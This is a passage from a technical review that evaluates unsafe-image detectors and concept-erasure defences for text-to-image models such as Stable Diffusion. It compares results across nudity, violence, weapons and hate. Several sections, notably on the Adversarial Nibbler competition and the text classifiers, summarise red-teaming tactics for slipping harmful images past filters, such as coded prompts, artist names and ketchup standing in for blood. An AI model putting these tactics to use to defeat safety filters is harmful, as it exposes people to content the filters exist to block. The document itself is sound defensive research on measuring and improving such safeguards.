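Q16 also uses CLIP, but it was built from rated pictures instead of a list of forbidden things. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, designed it to find offensive or threatening pictures in research collections. They started with pictures that 2,716 people had rated on moral grounds, kept 962 with low ratings and 712 with high ones, and left out those in between. They then searched for the two embeddings, one negative and one positive,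 that best separated the two groups. Q16 flags a new image if it lies closer to the negative embedding than to the positive one.

Q16 sorted 96 per cent of the rated pictures correctly in cross-validation, but these were the clear cases. The collection covers harm, inequality, degradation and exploitation, so Q16 responds to far more than the Stable Diffusion checker does. It also responds to things that people merely dislike, and in ImageNet it flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders.

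In one of the few results for weapons, Q16 flagged 725 ImageNet pictures of revolvers, more than for any other class except gas masks and guillotines. ImageNet averages about 1,330 pictures per class, so this is probably a little over half of its revolvers. If every gun counts as unsafe, Q16 probably missed nearly half of them, but if a catalogue photograph of a revolver is harmless, it raised more than 700 false alarms. Schramowski and colleagues note that such objects may not be inappropriate in a collection meant for object recognition, and they want people to check whatever Q16 selects.

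### The Adversarial Nibbler competition

A test of detectors needs images that people have judged independently. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) collected such images through a public competition from July to October 2023. Participants looked for prompts that seemed harmless but produced harmful images. For each prompt, the website showed up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and the participant submitted a harmful one. 88 people submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs.

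Five professional raters, from a pool of 14, judged each pair. The team counted an image as unsafe unless at least three of the five called it safe, and assigned it to a category if at least two raters did. They then ran two sets of proprietary classifiers, five on the prompts and seven on the images. A prompt or image counted as flagged if any classifier in its set flagged it.

The table shows recall, the share of unsafe items that the classifiers flagged. The text column covers prompts and the image column covers pictures. Neither includes Q16 or the Stable Diffusion checker.

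| Type of harm in the image | Number of pairs | Recall of the five text classifiers | Recall of the seven image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 805 | 21.4% | 99.5% |
| Violent | 259 | 38.8% | 58.8% |
| Other | 96 | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 21 | 42.9% | 23.5% |
| Hateful | 12 | 50.0% | 30.0% |

The image classifiers missed about 4 of 795 unsafe sexual images and 100 of 243 unsafe violent ones, a difference much too large to be chance. The figure for hate is far less certain because it comes from only ten images, of which the classifiers caught three.

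However, the violent images were unusually difficult. Participants often got gore by asking for things that look like blood, such as ketchup, red paint or wine. A classifier trained on photographs of real injuries could easily miss a drunk man lying in grape juice, even if most raters found the picture violent. Recall on ordinary violent images may therefore be higher than 58.8 per cent. The competition also provides little evidence about weapons, since its definition of violence required brutal acts, blood or injury, and a picture of a man calmly aiming a pistol might not have counted.

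Quaye and colleagues ran the Stable Diffusion checker on the same images, and it flagged 40 per cent of the unsafe ones. About three quarters of the unsafe images were sexual, so even if the checker flagged only sexual ones, it caught at most 54 per cent of them. A filter built for nudity can therefore still be poor at finding it. The competition may understate the checker's performance, because the image generators had some safety filtering of their own, which may have removed the most obvious nudes before participants saw them.

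### Why the text classifiers did worse on sex

The order reverses for prompts, where the text classifiers caught 38.8 per cent of the unsafe prompts behind violent images but only 21.4 per cent of those behind sexual ones. Vocabulary explains much of this gap, because the violent prompts give a filter that reads only text more signs of unsafe content. The words most typical of the violent prompts included "knife", "zombie" and "slaughterhouse", alongside innocent words such as "ketchup". Those most typical of the sexual prompts were "art", "artgerm", "rutkowski" and "artstation", which refer to artists and an art website.

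The raters judged that 461 prompts used coded language. The text classifiers caught only 8.8 per cent of the unsafe prompts in this group, while the image classifiers caught 98.9 per cent of the unsafe pictures. Nudity is still easy to recognise in a picture when the user has disguised the request for it.

The rating procedure may also have lowered the text figures. Raters judged the image first, then the prompt, with the image still available. Someone who has just seen a nude may rate a prompt listing painters' names as unsafe, even if the words alone would have seemed harmless.

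Some text filters recognise violence better than sexual content, and others do worse. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, mixed I2P prompts with equal numbers of ordinary photo captions, so guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI's moderation service classified 70 per cent correctly in the violence test and 58 per cent in the sexual one. Microsoft's Azure service classified 49.5 per cent correctly for violence and 63.5 per cent for sexual content.

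### Detectors that cover more categories

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight detectors on about 10,000 images from the web and from Lexica, the source of I2P's prompts. Three of the researchers labelled the images in 11 categories. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. A dash means the team did not consider the detector to cover the category. The last row comes from a separate test of a newer detector, ImageGuard.

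| Detector | Sexual | Violent | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.624 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.785 | – | – |
| Q16 | – | 0.648 | 0.533 |
| Multi-headed Safety Classifier | 0.757 | 0.426 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that reads images | 0.847 | 0.738 | 0.423 |
| ImageGuard, on its own test set | 0.930 | 0.737 | 0.619 |

Every detector that covers sexual, violent and hateful content does best on sexual content and worst on hate. But NudeNet scores slightly lower on sexual images than Q16 does on violent ones, so researchers can't assume their nudity figures are accurate just because nudity is easier to detect. Qu and colleagues found that NudeNet and similar detectors often missed nudity in artistic styles, which are common in generated images.

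The row for the Multi-headed Safety Classifier matters because Yuan and colleagues used this detector for PromptGuard's transfer matrix, the best transfer evidence so far. On AI-generated images alone, it scored 0.815 for sexual content and 0.533 for violence. The finding that a sexual suffix halves the number of violent images therefore depends on a detector that makes many mistakes about violence.

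ImageGuard is part of the test collection *T2ISafety* (2025). Li, Shi and colleagues had ten people label 68,000 images and trained a language model that accepts pictures to reproduce the labels. Before this training, the model scored 0.305 on sexual images and 0.126 on violent ones. Training on many categories raised both scores greatly but did not close the gap between them. Part of the remaining gap may come from the scoring rule, which requires ImageGuard to name the right category. If it calls a bloody picture "disturbing" when the annotators chose "violence", it loses marks even though it would still have blocked the picture.

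ImageGuard has no category for weapons. Its "violence" category covers physical harm, abuse, blood, self-harm and torture, and its "illegal activity" category includes robbery and explosions. A portrait of someone holding a rifle does not clearly fit any of these, so a high score for violence would not show that ImageGuard can detect guns.

LlavaGuard, another vision-language safety model, scored 0.400 on the harmful-content part of ImageGuard's test set and 0.537 on UnsafeBench's. The first test again required ImageGuard's category names, which put LlavaGuard at some disadvantage. Li and colleagues don't break down LlavaGuard's results by category, so their comparison doesn't show whether it detects nudity better than violence.

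A detector's score can depend heavily on the test procedure. According to *KidsNanny* (2026), Google's team reported an F1 score of 64.2 per cent for its ShieldGemma 2 detector on UnsafeBench's sexual images, but the KidsNanny team measured 76.7 per cent. The KidsNanny team suggests that the alarm threshold, the instructions to the model or the choice of test images could explain the difference. The 12.5-point gap is as large as many of the differences between defences.

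### Detection during generation

Yang and colleagues' own detector works before the image is finished. It uses a small neural network to classify the noise that Stable Diffusion predicts at the fifth of 50 steps, and stops generation if the noise is classified as unsafe. The team trained it on 200 prompts from each I2P category and the same total number of captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

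Its accuracy was similar across all seven categories: 89.5 per cent for sexual content, 89 for violence, 89 for illegal activity and between 89.5 and 95.7 for the other four. However, the detector may have learned to tell I2P prompts from photo captions instead of unsafe images from safe ones, in which case these scores wouldn't show that it recognises violence as well as nudity. Many I2P prompts are full of artistic terms, and Yang and colleagues labelled all of them unsafe, although most do not reliably produce inappropriate images. They could rule this out by testing the detector on harmless prompts from Lexica.

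Their tests with disguised prompts covered only sexual content, because it was the only type that every defence in the comparison supported. They also plotted the predicted noise for 50 prompts about shootings and 50 about nudity, and the two groups formed largely separate clusters. A detector trained only on nudity might therefore miss shootings, but they did not train one.

Their comparison with older defences used NudeNet, a nudity detector, to calculate attack success against ESD and safety guidance in all seven categories. The published attack success rate for ESD is 76 per cent on sexual prompts, 97 per cent on violent ones and 99 per cent on those about illegal activity. NudeNet can hardly have found nudity in 99 per cent of the images about illegal activity, so the figures would make more sense as the share of images in which it found none. Either way, they don't measure whether the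 images showed violence or crime.

### Two detectors, two scales

Studies of transfer, including *When Safety Collides*, commonly score sexual prompts with NudeNet and all other prompts with Q16. Other studies count an image as unsafe if either detector flags it. This combination scored 0.665 on UnsafeBench.

Safety checkers can give widely different figures for the same images. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, used language models to expand 1,000 competition prompts into about 27,650 and generated some 138,000 images. Of the images based on violent prompts, Q16 flagged 20 per cent as unsafe, NudeNet 26 per cent and the Stable Diffusion checker 38 per cent. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged the most even though it does not test for violence. Nobody labelled these images by hand, so it may have found real nudity or raised false alarms.

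Even the two nudity detectors gave conflicting results about which set of prompts was worse. Across all categories, NudeNet flagged 41 per cent of the images from the original prompts and 31 per cent of those from the expanded set. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 15 per cent of the images from the original prompts and 36 per cent of those from the expanded set.

Recall and false alarms both affect a measured ratio:

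measured ratio = recall × true ratio + false-alarm rate × (1 − true ratio)

If 40 per cent of the images from a set of violent prompts were unsafe, a detector with 59 per cent recall and no false alarms would report about 24 per cent (0.59 × 40). If the same share of images from a set of sexual prompts were unsafe, a detector with the 99.5 per cent recall that the proprietary classifiers had for sexual images would report almost 40 per cent. A reader comparing the two figures would conclude that the model produces far less violence than nudity, although the true rates are equal. False alarms raise the reported rate. If the weaker detector also flagged a tenth of the harmless images, it would report about 30 per cent.

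Detector errors affect the share of protection retained less than they affect the raw ratios. If a detector has the same recall and false-alarm rate for every version of the model, its errors shrink the numerator and denominator of that share by the same factor, which cancels out. A constant 59 per cent recall would therefore not distort the finding that sexual guidance keeps 57 per cent of the available protection against violence.

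The errors may not stay constant, though, because a defence can change how recognisable the remaining violence is. For example, the undefended model's true ratio might be 40 per cent, and a pornography defence might leave it there but make the pictures less graphic. If recall then drops from 59 to 40 per cent, the measured ratio falls from 23.6 to 16 per cent. If a violence defence lowers the true ratio to 10 per cent and recall stays at 59 per cent, the measured ratio is 5.9 per cent. The pornography defence then appears to provide 43 per cent of the violence defence's protection (7.6 ÷ 17.7), even though it has not lowered the true ratio.

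Qu and colleagues applied an oil-painting style to 17 unsafe photographs at increasing strengths and kept only the versions that still showed the unsafe content. NudeNet, Q16 and a third detector generally recognised fewer of these as the style grew stronger. The sample is small, but a defence that changes an image's style or mood could also cause detectors to miss unsafe content.

### What would put the figures on one scale

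Using one judge for every category would remove some of the confusion, because a single model with one set of written definitions would treat a bloody nude the same way whichever prompt produced it. But its recall would still differ between categories, as ImageGuard's scores of 0.930 and 0.737 suggest.

Researchers therefore also need human labels. They could draw a random sample of images from each combination of defence and category, hide which defence produced them, and ask several people to judge them. About 200 images per combination would put a true ratio of 40 per cent within roughly 7 points. If this is too imprecise, the labels can be used to estimate the detector's errors and correct its count on a larger set:

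true ratio = (measured ratio − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

The correction needs a separate estimate for each defence, since a defence can alter the recall.

People disagree too. The UnsafeBench annotators reached only moderate agreement, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For weapons, judges could avoid some of this disagreement by answering separately whether a picture shows a weapon and whether it shows one in a threatening or otherwise unsafe way. Separate answers would also show whether a defence erases every gun or spares lawful pictures.

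## How evenly do defences meant for all categories protect against each one?

A defence that covers every category in its keywords or training data can still protect well against one and badly against another. Recent comparisons show wide gaps, but the least protected category varies between them. SAFREE stops most of the violence but lets through most of the pornography on one set of prompts, and does the reverse on another.

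### A test set with a category for weapons

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,432 prompts in six categories and 14 subcategories drawn from the usage policies of seven AI companies and image platforms. One subcategory is "weapons and conflicts". Another, "borderline pornography", covers suggestive poses, expressions and clothing without nudity, which is close to sexualised imagery.

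The team started with 12,251 prompts, some of them from I2P and other earlier sets, and used GPT-4o to rewrite them so that they clearly described the intended image. GPT-4o refused to rewrite the pornographic prompts, so the team trained a Llama model on the other rewrites and used it for those. They then generated four images per prompt with two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and dropped prompts whose images lacked the intended content. The remaining prompts describe their content much more directly than I2P's do.

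The weapons subcategory is still mixed. According to the team's annotations, 42 per cent of its examples are included because they show weapons such as guns, knives or tanks. Another 30 per cent show fighting or abuse, and 28 per cent suggest a violent confrontation.

To judge the images, people first described what made each prompt's pictures risky, such as a visible sword. A small vision-language model then checked whether each new image matched the description for its prompt. It identified 96 per cent of the risky weapons images this way, compared with 77 per cent when it had only the general definition of the category. These figures cover only risky images, so they do not show how often the model flags safe ones. The model might also classify a picture as safe when a defence has replaced the sword with a pistol, because the description mentions only a sword.

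### Weapons beside pornography

The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of two images was unsafe, with no added defence.

| Model | Explicit pornography | Borderline pornography | Weapons and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| PixArt-alpha | 20.8 | 59.5 | 92.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70.7 | 66.3 | 83.0 |
| FLUX | 95.5 | 95.7 | 93.6 |
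| CogView4 | 76.0 | 83.1 | 95.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.4 | 88.3 | 95.0 |
| Janus Pro | 97.4 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| HiDream | 78.1 | 88.4 | 97.1 |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that PixArt-alpha's developers built in some restraint on pornography, because its images often don't match explicit prompts. If so, that restraint had no noticeable effect on weapons and only partly limited suggestive images.

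Tests of filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 give more direct evidence. An image filter that recognises pornography well cut the rate for explicit prompts from 97.6 to 17.2 per cent, but the rate for weapons only from 84.6 to 81.6 per cent. Q16, the matching filter for weapons, cut the weapons rate to 36.5 per cent. The pornography filter therefore achieved about 6 per cent of Q16's reduction for weapons.

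The same filter lowered the rate for borderline pornography from 92.3 to 10.9 per cent. It may have done so by catching actual nudity rather than sexualised imagery, because "nude" and "topless" are among the 20 most common keywords in the borderline prompts, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 probably drew a lot of nudity in response.

A filter that looks for risky words in the prompt left 2.1 per cent of pornographic prompts and 22.2 per cent of weapons prompts unsafe. Zhang and colleagues took its word list from the test prompts, so it would miss more in ordinary use. With all four filters together, none of the pornographic prompts remained unsafe, but 18.1 per cent of the weapons prompts did.

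### Nine defences on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues also tested nine defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They set up each one to cover pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activity together, which is joint training or, for methods that only need keywords, its equivalent. The last column gives the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their text on ordinary prompts.

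| Defence | Explicit pornography: unsafe | Violence: unsafe | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 31.0 |
| Negative prompt | 85.9% | 24.5% | 29.8 |
| Safety guidance | 87.4% | 17.9% | 30.0 |
| SAFREE | 87.9% | 23.2% | 30.0 |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 29.7 |
| RECE | 39.9% | 20.0% | 28.4 |
| SPEED | 67.0% | 36.4% | 29.8 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.0 |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 25.1 |
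| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 30.5 |

The first three defences steer generation without changing the model. UCE, RECE and SPEED calculate new weights for the layers through which the prompt influences the image, and the last three retrain the model.

Eight of the nine defences leave more pornography than violence, although the field emphasises nudity. For safety guidance, this is probably because directions in a combined keyword list can cancel each other out. *When Safety Collides* found that this weakened protection against sexual content most. TRCE is the exception, and Zhang and colleagues credit its retraining of the visual layers, which suits pornography because pornographic images look relatively alike.

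"Violence" here combines weapons and blood, and the team gives no separate figure for weapons. A rough upper limit can still be worked out from the undefended rates, which were 84.6 per cent for weapons, 67.6 per cent for blood and 74.2 per cent for the two combined. These rates imply that about 39 per cent of the violent prompts concern weapons. If every remaining failure were a weapons prompt, MACE would leave 3 per cent of weapons prompts unsafe (1.1 ÷ 0.39), TRCE 29 per cent and safety guidance 46 per cent.

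MACE therefore almost certainly stops most of the weapons images when it has been set to block them. It also damages ordinary pictures more than any other defence in the table, and a judge checking for guns will count an unrecognisable picture as safe.

### Three figures in each cell

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) count such failures separately in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They took the 60 prompts with the highest Q16 toxicity from each I2P category and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.4. A vision-language model labelled each image safe, partly harmful, fully harmful or "not relevant", meaning that it no longer shows the kind of subject in question.

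Each cell below gives the percentages of successes (safe or partly harmful images), fully harmful images and irrelevant images. Every defence covers all seven categories at once.

| Category | No defence | UCE | SAFREE | Example-based guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 68.3 / 28.3 / 3.3 | 80.0 / 6.7 / 13.3 | 85.0 / 0.0 / 15.0 | 88.3 / 1.7 / 10.0 |
| Violence | 36.7 / 61.7 / 1.7 | 53.3 / 36.7 / 10.0 | 48.3 / 43.3 / 8.3 | 85.0 / 3.3 / 11.7 |
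| Self-harm | 43.3 / 55.0 / 1.7 | 33.3 / 20.0 / 46.7 | 36.7 / 13.3 / 50.0 | 66.7 / 5.0 / 28.3 |
| Shocking | 15.0 / 85.0 / 0.0 | 18.3 / 80.0 / 1.7 | 25.0 / 68.3 / 6.7 | 88.3 / 1.7 / 10.0 |
| Illegal activity | 31.7 / 65.0 / 3.3 | 25.0 / 18.3 / 56.7 | 40.0 / 16.7 / 43.3 | 65.0 / 3.3 / 31.7 |
| Harassment | 25.0 / 73.3 / 1.7 | 16.7 / 48.3 / 35.0 | 33.3 / 13.3 / 53.3 | 60.0 / 13.3 / 26.7 |
| Hate | 25.0 / 73.3 / 1.7 | 20.0 / 53.3 / 26.7 | 25.0 / 41.7 / 33.3 | 58.3 / 26.7 / 15.0 |

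UCE's success rate on hate was 20 per cent because about 53 per cent of the images were hateful and another 27 per cent had lost the subject. On illegal activity, UCE cut fully harmful images from 65 to 18 per cent, but its success rate fell because more than half of the images became irrelevant. The drop in harmful images would be a large improvement by a conventional unsafe ratio, and it is one for a company that only wants to keep such images off its site.

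The judge agreed with human raters on 93 per cent of sexual images and 90 per cent of violent ones, but on only 79 per cent of hateful images and 70 per cent of harassing ones. The categories with the lowest scores are therefore among the least reliably scored. Each category has 60 prompts, so UCE's five-point fall on hate amounts to three images.

### Steering one region at a time

The last column of that table is the team's own method. It divides each category into four "families" and pairs unsafe phrases with safe ones. For violence, one family pairs "knife attack" and "weapon threat" with "handshake" and "calm conversation". Like safety guidance, the method leaves the model's weights alone. It waits until the picture starts moving towards a category, which it measures by the cosine between the prompt's direction and the category's. It then uses the network's attention layers to find which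 parts of the picture match which family, and changes only those:

noise to remove = ordinary prediction + s × sum over families of [mask × (safe direction − harmful direction)]

Each mask marks one family's region, and s sets the strength. Where regions overlap, only the direction of the family with the strongest match is used, so directions don't cancel by being summed.

This gives the highest success rate in every category, but protection is still uneven, ranging from 88.3 per cent for sexual and shocking content to 58.3 per cent for hate. Generating an image also takes about 5.3 times as long.

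How well the method protects against one category also depends on which others it covers. It succeeded on 88.3 per cent of violent prompts when it covered violence alone. Adding sexual content lowered this to 63.3 per cent, adding shocking content as well raised it to 76.7 per cent, and covering all seven categories raised it to 85.0 per cent. Kil and colleagues suggest that neighbouring categories can catch content that a single one would miss. That could explain the recovery but not the initial drop, which they do not explain.

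### What an average hides

UCE's average success rate across the seven categories, 35.2 per cent, is a poor guide to how well it protects against sexual content or hate. Its success rate is 80 per cent for sexual content and 20 per cent for hate. The rate for harassment is lower still, at just over a fifth of the rate for sexual content.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. UCE's mean for the six non-sexual categories is 27.8 per cent, so if sexual prompts make up a share w of the test and the others divide the rest equally,

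average = w × 80.0 + (1 − w) × 27.8

With equal categories, w is one seventh and UCE averages 35.2 per cent. The undefended model scores 35.0 per cent, so UCE appears almost useless. If half the prompts are sexual, UCE's average rises to 53.9 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. The undefended model then scores 48.9 per cent, which puts UCE five points ahead.

Much of the spread between categories exists without UCE, since the undefended model already succeeds on 68.3 per cent of sexual prompts and 25 per cent of hateful ones. UCE adds about 12 points for sexual content and 17 for violence, so it improves protection somewhat more against violence, even though its score there is much lower.

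### Why the rankings conflict

The same starting point helps explain the contradictory results for SAFREE. Kil and colleagues found that none of the images from sexual prompts were fully harmful, but 43.3 per cent of those from violent prompts were. Zhang and colleagues found that 87.9 per cent of explicit prompts produced unsafe images, compared with 23.2 per cent of violent ones.

Without a defence, only 28.3 per cent of the sexual prompts in I2P produced a fully harmful image, compared with 97.6 per cent of the explicit ones in T2I-RiskyPrompt. SAFREE evidently works on prompts that hint at nudity but not on those that explicitly request it. The scoring widens the gap, because Kil and colleagues count a partly harmful image as a success for the defence, while Zhang and colleagues give the defence two chances to fail on each prompt. Comparisons of how well a defence handles pornography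 and violence therefore mean little unless the two sets of prompts are about equally likely to produce harmful images without it.

### Is violence harder to erase?

Defences still protect less well against violence than against nudity when they are retrained for one category at a time, which removes any conflict between categories. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) erased nudity, violence and illegal activity separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary I2P prompts, ESD cut the unsafe ratio by 85 per cent for nudity, 37 per cent for violence and 23 per cent for illegal activity. Their own method, S-GRACE, cut it by 98, 84 and 68 per cent.

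The differences grew when an attacker optimised the prompts. Under one attack, S-GRACE let through 13 per cent of nudity prompts, 38 per cent of violent ones and 73 per cent of those about illegal activity. Yin and colleagues call complete erasure of violence and illegal activity "an open challenge".

S-GRACE searches for an embedding that still makes the partly erased model draw the concept, then retrains the text encoder to move that embedding away from the concept. It repeats this four times. The researchers believe that it works poorly on violence because the concept has a more complex meaning, so the search keeps finding embeddings for something close to violence and the erasure removes the wrong thing.

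To check, they generated images from the embeddings that the search had found and measured how well these matched a short description. The score was 27.7 for nudity, 22.6 for violence and 20.8 for illegal activity, but only 20.2 for churches, which S-GRACE erased almost perfectly. The team argues that churches had disappeared after two rounds, leaving nothing to find, whereas the violence embeddings failed to capture violence from the beginning. The score alone can't distinguish these two cases, though the explanation is plausible and they publish the images. The word "violence" may also fit any single picture only loosely. Scoring violent images from the undefended model against the same description would show whether it does.

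The experiments on example-based guidance partly support the explanation. When Kil and colleagues merged each category's four families into one direction, success stayed at 98.3 per cent on sexual prompts but fell by about 12 percentage points for self-harm and 10 for illegal activity, as one would expect if those two categories take several forms. It fell by only 3.3 points, or two images, for violence.

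The detectors may also exaggerate the difference. Yin and colleagues used NudeNet to detect nudity and Q16 to detect the other two categories. Q16's false alarms would keep the violence figure above zero even if erasure were perfect.

### Adding violence to the training data

The most even results come from a defence whose developers added the missing categories to its training. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes this defence, which retrains the text encoder to give an unsafe prompt the embedding of a safe counterpart. The researchers trained their main version on 6,911 pairs of sexual and safe prompts, and added 8,931 pairs on violence and illegal activity for a broader version.

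On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the broader version lowered the average unsafe ratio across six I2P categories from 30.1 to 1.4 per cent, as measured by Q16. Violence fell from 41.9 to 2.7 per cent, illegal activity from 19.4 to 0.4, and shocking content from 41.4 to 3.0, the highest ratio left in any category. UCE left 14.5 per cent in the same comparison.

This is joint training rather than transfer, since the training combined violent, illegal and sexual pairs. Four of the six categories (hate, self-harm, harassment and shocking content) are not named in the added data, so some protection may have spread to them, but it could have come from any of the three kinds of pair. Yousaf and colleagues already had a version trained on sexual pairs alone, and testing it on the same six categories would have measured transfer directly.

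Covering more categories may also do more damage to ordinary pictures. The team's main point is that CLIP scores don't reveal such damage, such as a wrong number of dogs or a vase in the wrong colour. They prefer TIFA, which is based on detailed questions about each image. The sexual-only version nearly matches the undefended model on both measures, with a TIFA score of 75.4 against 76.3 and a CLIP score of 26.4 against 26.5. For the broader version, besides the category results, they report only a CLIP score, which falls to 24.9. Other defences in the paper with CLIP scores between 24.6 and 25.5 lost 3 to 8 per cent of their TIFA score. Kil and colleagues also found that Q16 often classifies collapsed images as safe, so some of the 1.4 per cent result could reflect damaged pictures.

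### How much of this applies to newer models

Nearly all these figures for how defences perform in each category come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which date from 2022. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models without defences, but they tested the nine defences only on version 1.4. Yin and colleagues tested S-GRACE on the larger Stable Diffusion XL for nudity and an artistic style, but not for violence. Yousaf and colleagues also tested sexual content on version 2.1, where an average of 12.2 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.2 per cent on version 1.4.

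Kil and colleagues went furthest, testing defences on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. On Stable Diffusion 3, the average success rate across the I2P categories was 41.2 per cent without a defence, 47.9 with SAFREE, 48.6 with UCE and 65.0 with their own method. SAFREE had clearly outperformed UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the ranking of defences can change with the model.

A weapons defence may also have more unsafe images to prevent on newer models. HiDream produced an unsafe image for 97.1 per cent of the weapons prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt, compared with 84.6 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Part of that difference may come from the screening, which kept only prompts that worked on two recent models, but Zhang and colleagues point out that stronger models also follow complicated instructions better, including harmful ones.

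## Does removing pornography from the training data reduce other unsafe images?

Removing pornography from a model's training data makes the model generate less nudity, but there is little evidence that it also reduces violent images. The studies so far do not directly test its effect on images of weapons.

Before training, developers use a classifier to score how likely each image in the dataset is to be pornographic, then remove every image that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more pornography but also discards more harmless images.

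In theory, removing pornography from the training data should hardly affect a model's ability to draw guns. A model learns to draw a pistol from captioned pictures of pistols, and a pornography classifier gives most of those a low score. If the filter removes 5 per cent of the collection and no gun pictures, gun pictures become about 5 per cent more common in what is left (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05). The filter could still reduce the model's output of gun images indirectly. Some pornography includes weapons, and an overly strict filter may discard so many harmless pictures of people that the model gets worse at drawing people, including people with guns.

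### The DALL-E 2 filters

In 2022 OpenAI filtered both sexual images and graphic violence out of the training data for DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company defined each category, gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled images the classifier had flagged, which helped reduce false alarms. To find unsafe images the classifier was missing, the engineers searched the unlabelled collection for images similar to those it had wrongly passed.

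OpenAI set cautious thresholds for its filters because it is easier to add a concept to a model later than to remove one it has already learned. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the collection, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules.

To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it, but OpenAI gives no figures. For the prompt "military protest", the filtered copy almost never drew guns. The most likely explanation is the violence filter, which probably removed many pictures of armed people. The example therefore suggests that filtering can reduce images of guns, but not that a pornography filter would.

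The filters also unintentionally made the word "woman" 14 per cent less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6 per cent less frequent. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, while the one trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the training data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased.

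As a remedy, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

A separate classifier estimates these probabilities by predicting which of the two collections an image came from. If it gives an image an 80 per cent chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, that image counts four times (0.8 ÷ 0.2). With these weights, the change in frequency shrank to about 1 per cent for both words. OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for DALL-E 3 and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexualisation, partly to reduce the bias against women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

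### Stable Diffusion 2 as a natural experiment

Stability AI filtered only adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, so that model is closer to a test of the question. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports the reasoning of Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company. He said no critic could explain why it would make sense to publish a model that covered both sexual content and images of children.

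The developers used a detector from LAION, the organisation that compiled the training images. The model card on Microsoft Azure lists a threshold of 0.1, so the developers would have dropped even a picture that scored 0.15. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". For version 2.1, Stability AI loosened the filter and trained the model further.

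Version 2.1 produced less nudity than version 1.4 in tests by Li and colleagues. The share of I2P's sexual prompts that produced at least one unsafe image in five tries fell from 40 to 32 per cent, and the share for MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts fell from 85 to 21 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues compared the same two versions on all four of their categories. The table gives the percentage of unsafe images according to two detectors.

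| Test prompts | Multi-headed Safety Classifier: version 1.4 | Multi-headed Safety Classifier: version 2.1 | LlavaGuard: version 1.4 | LlavaGuard: version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 71.17 | 45.67 | 72.17 | 53.12 |
| Violent | 30.00 | 33.83 | 43.67 | 41.30 |
| Political | 36.17 | 38.83 | 21.83 | 13.67 |
| Disturbing | 19.50 | 19.67 | 16.17 | 10.83 |

Both detectors flagged far fewer sexual images. For violence, one flagged slightly more images and the other slightly fewer, and either change could be due to chance if each figure is based on about 600 images. LlavaGuard also flagged about a third fewer unsafe images for political and disturbing prompts, but the other detector's results do not confirm this. The model may have become worse at drawing politicians because its training data had fewer images of people, but this is a guess.

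Schramowski and colleagues tested version 2.0, which had the stricter filter, on all seven I2P categories. The unsafe ratio for sexual prompts fell from 35 to 29 per cent. It changed by no more than one percentage point for violence, self-harm and shocking content, and rose from 34 to 37 per cent for illegal activity, 40 to 44 for hate and 34 to 40 for harassment. The overall ratio went from 39 to 40 per cent, which doesn't show the fall for sexual prompts.

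Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found similar results in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*. Two of the researchers compared images from versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL by eye, and judged that the sexual images had become safer while the violent, disturbing, hateful and political ones remained about as unsafe as before. They used only 30 prompts and give no figures for this comparison. They suggest that the other categories received less attention, since the makers of the LAION-5B collection reported labelling only pornographic or sexualised content.

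They also found that version 2.1 had become safer on openly sexual words but still drew nude women when a prompt named certain artists, such as Bouguereau. This may explain why the fall on I2P, which has many artistic prompts, was small.

### What else changed in version 2

As well as filtering the training data, Stability AI replaced the text encoder between the versions, and Schramowski and colleagues call version 2.0 "essentially a different model". A new encoder can change how the model interprets any prompt, so it could have hidden a fall in violence or caused part of the fall in nudity. This is a particular concern for the MMA-Diffusion prompts, which were optimised mathematically, probably against the older encoder.

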